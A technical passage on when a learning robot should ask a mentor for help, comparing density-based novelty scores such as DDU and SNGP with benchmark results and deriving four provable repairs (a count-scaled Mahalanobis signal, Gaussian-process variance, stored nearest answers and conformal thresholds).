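Many systems would retrain their network on the mentor's answers. This moves the features, so the old counts no longer match the cells. The robot could pass its stored pictures through the new network and count again, but a cell that had 415 answers might now have 200, and the robot would start asking there again. The limit of 41,500 then applies to each version of the network separately. With a new version every 10,000 steps, the limit for a million steps is over four million, so it would allow the robot to ask at every step.

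Retraining is a bigger problem for soundness, because Hoeffding's inequality requires that the cells don't depend on the answers in them. Suppose the right probability is 0.5 everywhere, so the answers are coin flips, and the network is flexible enough to memorize them. Retraining can then move every picture with a "yes" into one group of cells and every picture with a "no" into another. Each cell's average would be 1 or 0, which is wrong by 0.5 even if it comes from thousands of answers. The robot would need fresh answers after each retraining, or at least answers that weren't used in it.

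A density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, and estimating it more accurately doesn't fix this. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, conclude that even an exact density is therefore unreliable for finding anomalies without further assumptions. Suppose each value of a single feature is replaced by the share of the data below it. If the data leave no gaps, no information is lost, and a later layer can undo the change, so the network's predictions stay the same. But the new feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout and no input has an unusually low density.

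Freezing the network avoids these problems but makes any overlap in the features permanent. Suppose glass doors share a cell with open doorways, with one glass door for every nine open doorways. The mentor's answers in that cell average 0.9, so the robot reports a 90 per cent chance that it can pass, even in a corridor of glass doors, where the true chance is zero. More answers in that cell only make the robot more certain of the 0.9 estimate. Retraining might let the network distinguish the two, but the robot would then have to start counting again.

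## Existing density methods and repairs that come with proofs

Density methods are designed to keep the features of different inputs from overlapping during training. The usual cause of overlap is *feature collapse*, in which a network discards details its training task doesn't need and so gives some novel inputs the same features as familiar ones. DDU guards against this in the same way as SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). SNGP also replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

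### Keeping different inputs apart

Both methods aim for a feature map that roughly preserves distances. Mukhoti and colleagues write this as a condition with two positive constants, which should hold for all inputs $x$ and $x'$:

$$K_L\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; K_U\, d(x,x').$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the inputs themselves, for example between the pixel values of two photographs. The lower limit keeps different photographs from having the same features, and the upper limit keeps small changes in a photograph from changing its features much.

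Two design choices push a network towards this condition. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input instead of replacing the input, so the block turns $h$ into $h+g(h)$. Spectral normalization rescales the weight matrices during training to limit how much they can stretch any vector. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c<1$, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-c)\lVert h-h'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h+g(h)-h'-g(h')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\lVert h-h'\rVert .$$

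The limits multiply from block to block. After 16 blocks with $c=0.5$, $K_L$ is about 0.000015 and $K_U$ about 657, so the theory hardly rules out collapse. Real networks also reduce their inputs to fewer numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and any continuous map from all such pictures to a few hundred features must give some different pictures the same features. *probly* (2026) accordingly describes DDU's feature map as only "approximately bi-Lipschitz", where "bi-Lipschitz" is the technical name for the condition.

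If the condition held exactly, a limit on how fast the right answer changes with the pixels would also give a limit for the features. A right answer that changes by at most $L$ per unit of pixel distance would change by at most $L/K_L$ per unit of feature distance, a limit 65,536 times as large with these 16 blocks. But the right answer need not change slowly with the pixels. Suppose a photograph of an open doorway is 1 unit away from one of a glass door and 10 units away from one of the same doorway in bright sun. Even with much better constants, $K_L=0.5$ and $K_U=1.5$, the glass door's features lie within 1.5 of the open doorway's, while the sunlit doorway's lie at least 5 away. A score that measures feature distance from the open doorway must therefore rate the sunlit doorway as more novel than the glass door.

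The constraint may not be necessary for detecting novelty. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that DDU also works in VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalization, if the density uses features from an intermediate layer. With features from the usual layer, the density did not reliably separate familiar digits from novel pictures of clothing.

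### What the novelty tests found

DDU did well on standard tests. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of everyday images, and measured how well each score separated those images from pictures of house numbers. DDU's AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks, 0.940 for SNGP and 0.937 for DUQ. *Softmax entropy*, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes, reached 0.944. When the unfamiliar images showed other everyday objects, DDU scored 0.913 and the ensemble 0.921.

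ImageNet-O is a harder test, made up of pictures from unfamiliar classes that were selected because classifiers are confident about them. DDU's AUROC was 0.594 and 0.632 with two residual networks trained on ImageNet, and 0.517, almost chance, with VGG-16. The rival scores did no better on the residual networks. An agent using such a score would have to ask for help on a large share of familiar inputs to catch most of these novel ones.

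Mukhoti and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to asking a mentor. They started with 20 labelled digits, and in each round they labelled the five digits with the highest uncertainty and retrained the network. The network reached 90 per cent accuracy after 160 labels with DDU's score and after 245 with softmax entropy. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 or 185, depending on the uncertainty measure. When ambiguous digits outnumbered clear ones by 60 to 1, DDU reached 70 per cent accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy kept choosing ambiguous digits and never got much beyond 50 per cent. Low density is evidently a good guide to which labels are worth requesting. But the experimenters decided how many labels to request, and the network never had to act on a digit it hadn't asked about.

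They also report that density rises as the training set grows, as one would expect if low density indicated a lack of data. But each training set produced a new network with its own feature scale, so the rise can't be read as a count of answers.

More recent work has extended such scores to larger problems. *OCCUQ* applies DDU's approach to three-dimensional driving scenes, and its uncertainty scores separated scenes with moderately heavy simulated snow almost completely from clear ones. The test used uncertainty averaged over whole scenes, and telling whole scenes apart is easier than deciding about one object. According to *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), density methods detect novelty well but help only in some cases to choose which predictions to trust.

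### Separating right predictions from wrong ones

An agent that decides when to ask needs the second ability more. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested it in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* by computing the AUROC for wrong predictions against right ones. They call this calibration, although it measures only ranking. One test used CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five strengths. In two others, the network labeled every pixel of a street scene. The first of these used scenes with the same kinds of corruption. The second used scenes from a driving simulator, with midday scenes for training and low sun, dusk and rain for testing.

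| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted street scenes | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout (several passes with random parts switched off) | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU came last every time, though its networks were about as accurate as the others. In the simulator it was worse than chance, so pixels the network labeled wrongly tended to have slightly higher densities than pixels it labeled correctly. Postels and colleagues trace the weakness to the score itself, which ignores the prediction and depends on features that also contain information irrelevant to whether the prediction is right. They advise against scores based purely on distances or densities in feature space when the uncertainty has to indicate errors.

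SNGP does better because its uncertainty comes from its predictions. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that a good score should reflect an input's distance from both the training data and the boundary between classes, and SNGP's output combines the two. But it only matched plain softmax entropy in the simulator.

Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly training enforced the distance condition and tested the networks on rotated digits. Stronger enforcement didn't reliably improve the ranking for DDU, SNGP or DUQ. The researchers suspect that pixel distance is a poor measure of difference between images, which was also the problem with the sunlit doorway.

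### Novelty as a reason to call the expert

In a sequential task, a request for help also changes what happens next. Danesh and colleagues compared rules for when to ask in 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robotic manipulation tasks. The agent had mastered its training tasks and then faced different ones, where at every step it could give control to an expert or take it back. Because the agent had no access to the expert beforehand, they chose thresholds by simulating the situation in the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real agent as the expert. They rated each rule by its average reward across several sizes of penalty per request.

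Deep SVDD, a novelty score, trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and measures how far a new input lands from the centre. In 10 of the 19 environments tested, it did significantly worse than rules that used the agent's own action probabilities, such as the gap between the two most probable actions. No rule came first in more than three environments, and in several, asking for help at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated rules.

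Poor thresholds weren't the main reason, since choosing them under the real test conditions improved the results very little in most environments. But an ask rule trained with the expert on the test tasks did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments, which suggests that one threshold on one score is too simple. In 15 environments, these trained rules worked better with the raw observation than with only the agent's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't learn useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

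That finding also matters for feature densities, though Deep SVDD is not a Gaussian density and the benchmark did not test DDU. The rating also averages silent errors and needless asks together, so an agent with a good rating could still make a few very serious silent errors.

### Four repairs

None of these experiments establishes the missing relationship between the score and the error. Four changes to the score or its threshold make a proof possible, each under its own assumption.

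| Repair | Guarantee that returns | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Divide a Mahalanobis distance by the number of answers | Soundness over the whole run and a limit on the total number of asks | The right answer is a linear function of fixed features |
| Use the variance of a Gaussian process | The same | The right answer fits a fixed kernel |
| Store the features of answered inputs and ask by distance | A limit on the loss from each unaided action and on the total number of asks | Local generalization in fixed features |
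| Set a conformal threshold on the density score | An average rate of acting or of silent errors | Exchangeability |

### Dividing a distance by the number of answers

Let $\varphi=f(x)$ be the feature vector of a new input, with $d$ features and length at most 1. Let the rows of the matrix $\Phi$ be the feature vectors of the $N$ inputs that the mentor has answered. For a linear last layer, the natural signal is

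$$s^2(x)=\varphi^\top(\lambda I+\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\varphi .$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is $x^\top Qx$ from the linear learner of Walsh and colleagues, applied to features. It lies between $\lVert Qx\rVert^2$ and $\lVert Qx\rVert$, so if either $x^\top Qx$ or $\lVert Qx\rVert$ is low, the other is too.

To see how this relates to a novelty score, write $M=\Phi^\top\Phi/N$ for the average of the products of features. Then $\lambda I+\Phi^\top\Phi$ equals $N\left(M+\tfrac{\lambda}{N}I\right)$, and

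$$s^2(x)=\frac1N\;\varphi^\top\!\left(M+\tfrac{\lambda}{N}I\right)^{-1}\!\varphi .$$

Everything after $1/N$ is a squared Mahalanobis distance, measured from zero instead of from the mean and regularized by $\lambda/N$. If we add a constant feature and leave its weight unregularized, the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ return:

$$s^2(x)=\frac1N\left[1+(\varphi-\mu)^\top\!\left(\Sigma+\tfrac{\lambda}{N}I\right)^{-1}\!(\varphi-\mu)\right].$$

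So a robot that already computes a squared Mahalanobis distance only has to add 1 and divide by the number of answers to get the signal. If the squared distance is 3, the signal is 0.04 after 100 answers and 0.0004 after 10,000. But the distance must use one mean and one covariance for all answered inputs, instead of a separate mean for each class.

Dividing by $N$ makes the signal shrink as data accumulates and keeps it from rising again. Suppose wooden doors have the features $(1,0)$, glass doors have $(0,1)$, and $\lambda=1$. After 10 answers about glass doors and 990 about wooden ones, $s^2$ at a glass door is $1/11$, or 0.091, and the Mahalanobis distance in the first formula is 91. After 9,000 more answers about wooden doors, the distance rises to 909, but $s^2$ stays at 0.091.

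The ask budget follows from a determinant. Each ask at which $s^2\ge\tau$ multiplies the determinant of $\lambda I+\Phi^\top\Phi$ by at least $1+\tau$. The determinant starts at $\lambda^d$ and cannot exceed $(\lambda+N/d)^d$, so the number of asks $N$ satisfies

$$N\ln(1+\tau)\;\le\; d\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N}{\lambda d}\right).$$

The left side grows faster than the right, so the asks must end. For soundness, suppose the right answer is $\varphi^\top\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ has length at most $B$, and the mentor's answers add noise of size $R$, which is ½ for yes-or-no answers. A standard inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all inputs and all steps at once,

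$$|\hat y-y|\;\le\; s(x)\left[\sqrt\lambda\,B+R\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta+d\,\ln\!\left(1+\tfrac{N}{\lambda d}\right)}\,\right].$$

With $\lambda=B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, keeping every stated probability within 0.2 of the truth takes at most about 4,200 requests for help with two features, and about 300 million with 512. Unlike the bounds from covering arguments, this bound doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features, because in a linear model an answer at one input also informs predictions at others.

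SNGP is the closest existing method, since it builds up the same kind of matrix for its last layer. But it updates the hidden layers at the same time, so the matrix combines features from successive versions of the network, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Gaussian processes and their kernels

A Gaussian process can represent curved functions. Its *kernel* $k(x,x')$ states how closely the function's values at two inputs should agree. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values among the answered inputs, $k_N(x)$ the vector of kernel values between those inputs and the new one, and $\nu$ the variance of the noise. The process's uncertainty about the function at $x$ is then

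$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_N(x)^\top(K+\nu I)^{-1}k_N(x).$$

If the kernel is the dot product of two feature vectors and $\lambda=\nu$, this is exactly $\nu\,s^2(x)$, so the previous repair is a special case. *Distributionally Robust Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) points out that computing the variance doesn't require the answers. The variance therefore stays low even if the answers are inconsistent with the kernel, just as the linear signal did for $y=|x|$.

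Jung and Stone (2012), in *Gaussian processes for sample efficient reinforcement learning with RMAX-like exploration*, built an agent that modeled its world with a Gaussian process and explored where the model was uncertain. Grande, Walsh and How (2014), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, showed that Gaussian processes are KWIK learnable, which gave the first proof that an agent exploring with such a model is sample efficient. They also found that earlier methods without a model of the world could take exponentially many steps, and they tested a replacement on a five-dimensional aircraft simulator.

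A variance threshold $\tau$ can give both halves of a KWIK guarantee because of general properties of Gaussian processes. For soundness, suppose the true function has norm at most $B$ in the kernel's function space, which roughly limits how sharply it can bend. The prediction error is then at most $B\sigma(x)$ when answers are noise-free, and noise adds a term proportional to $\sigma(x)$. The bound has to hold for all inputs at once because an adversary may choose any of them. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) proves a bound at grid points and uses a limit on the function's slope to extend it to the inputs between them.

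For the ask budget, let $\gamma_N$ be the most information that any $N$ answers could provide about the function. An inequality that *Online Learning and Coverage of Unknown Fields Using Random-Feature Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses to limit regret implies that

$$N\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma_N}{\ln(1+\tau/\nu)},$$

because every ask with a variance of at least $\tau$ yields a minimum amount of information. For the popular squared-exponential kernel in $n$ dimensions, $\gamma_N$ grows roughly as $(\ln N)^{n+1}$ at most, so $N$ eventually overtakes it. With 64 dimensions and no constants, that happens at about $10^{168}$ asks.

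Unlike a density, the variance also depends on the amount of local evidence. *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (2019) bounds the variance using the number of samples near the input. In the simplest case, with $k(x,x)=1$ and $m$ answers at $x$ itself, the variance is at most $\nu/(m+\nu)$. This is about 0.0025 for $\nu=0.25$ and 100 answers.

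All of this assumes that the kernel stays fixed once the answers come in. In practice, people usually learn the kernel from the data, as Jung and Stone's agent does by adjusting its parameters. Suppose a robot has answers only for gaps between 80 and 100 cm, all of them "passable", and its kernel is $\exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$ for two gaps that differ by $r$. With a length scale $\ell$ of 5 cm, a noise-free answer at 90 cm leaves the variance at 70 cm at almost 1. Since all the answers agree, fitting the kernel may raise $\ell$ to a metre. The same answer then reduces the variance at 70 cm to 0.04, and the robot stops asking about gaps of that width although it has learned nothing new about them.

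A kernel on top of a trained network is also affected by any feature collapse in that network. Retraining the network restarts the limit on requests for help, as it did for the grid.

### Keeping the answers

The third repair requires no fitting. The robot stores the features of every input it has asked about, along with the mentor's action. For a new input, the robot finds the nearest stored input. If the two are within a distance $r$ of each other, the robot copies the stored action. Otherwise, it asks.

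Under local generalization, each copied action loses at most $Lr$ compared with the mentor's. The robot never asks about two inputs within $r$ of each other, so in a unit square with $r=0.1$ it asks at most 153 times, however long it runs. In ten dimensions, an adversary could force it to ask more than three billion times. The small losses can also add up over a long run. Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid this by having a separate learner propose the actions, which restores their limit on total regret if the mentor's policy is also learnable.

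This repair removes the risk that a smooth density is high where there are no data. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a study of brain-computer interfaces, makes the similar point that distance methods don't depend on a possibly wrong assumption about the shape of the data. But it also cites an argument that plain nearest-neighbour distance between features detects novelty poorly. A better record of past answers doesn't improve the features.

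### A threshold for the score as it is

The conformal repair keeps the density score and sets its threshold using held-out doorways that the technician has labelled. If the score ranked the robot's errors as badly as DDU's did in the driving simulator, the robot would ask for help about as often as it would with random scores.

Combined with the linear repair, this gives the score $(1+D^2)/N$, which puts doorways in the same order as the squared distance $D^2$ for a given set of answers. A conformal threshold depends only on that order, so dividing by $N$ changes no decision. For the rate of asking to fall, the robot needs a threshold that stays fixed as $N$ grows, and it then relies on linearity again.

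### What a user can check

With 512 features, some linear function will normally fit the first 512 answers exactly, whatever they are, so a good fit to those answers is no evidence of linearity. The robot can test its later predictions by asking for help at random doorways where it would have acted. If the answers are noise-free, one prediction outside the stated tolerance refutes the assumption. If 300 random checks find no such error, we can be 95 per cent confident that the robot makes them at fewer than 1 per cent of such doorways. This bound is an average over the doorways the robot now meets, although the linear guarantee was supposed to cover every doorway.

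Kernels allow a similar one-sided test of the norm bound $B$. Any function that passes through noise-free answers $y$ has a norm of at least $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$, so $B$ is too small if it falls below that value. The test can't confirm that $B$ is large enough, because the next answer may require a function with a larger norm.

Local generalization is harder to test because the agent doesn't observe payoffs. If the technician drives through one doorway and stops at another with the same features, the features may have collapsed, but both actions may also have been safe at both doorways. The robot would hardly ever find such a pair on its own, since it doesn't ask within $r$ of a stored answer. If it also asked at a random 1 per cent of doorways and 2 per cent were glass, then in every 5,000 doorways it would, on average, check one glass door and drive into about 99 others.

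Exchangeability is the easiest to monitor. Suppose the technician used 999 doorways to set a threshold at which the robot asks 10 per cent of the time. In the next 1,000 doorways it should ask about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 13, so 180 asks would be strong evidence that the building or its doorways have changed. But if the robot suddenly met a run of glass doors with the same features as open doorways, the number of asks would stay about the same, and the technician could detect the change only by getting labels for randomly chosen doorways.
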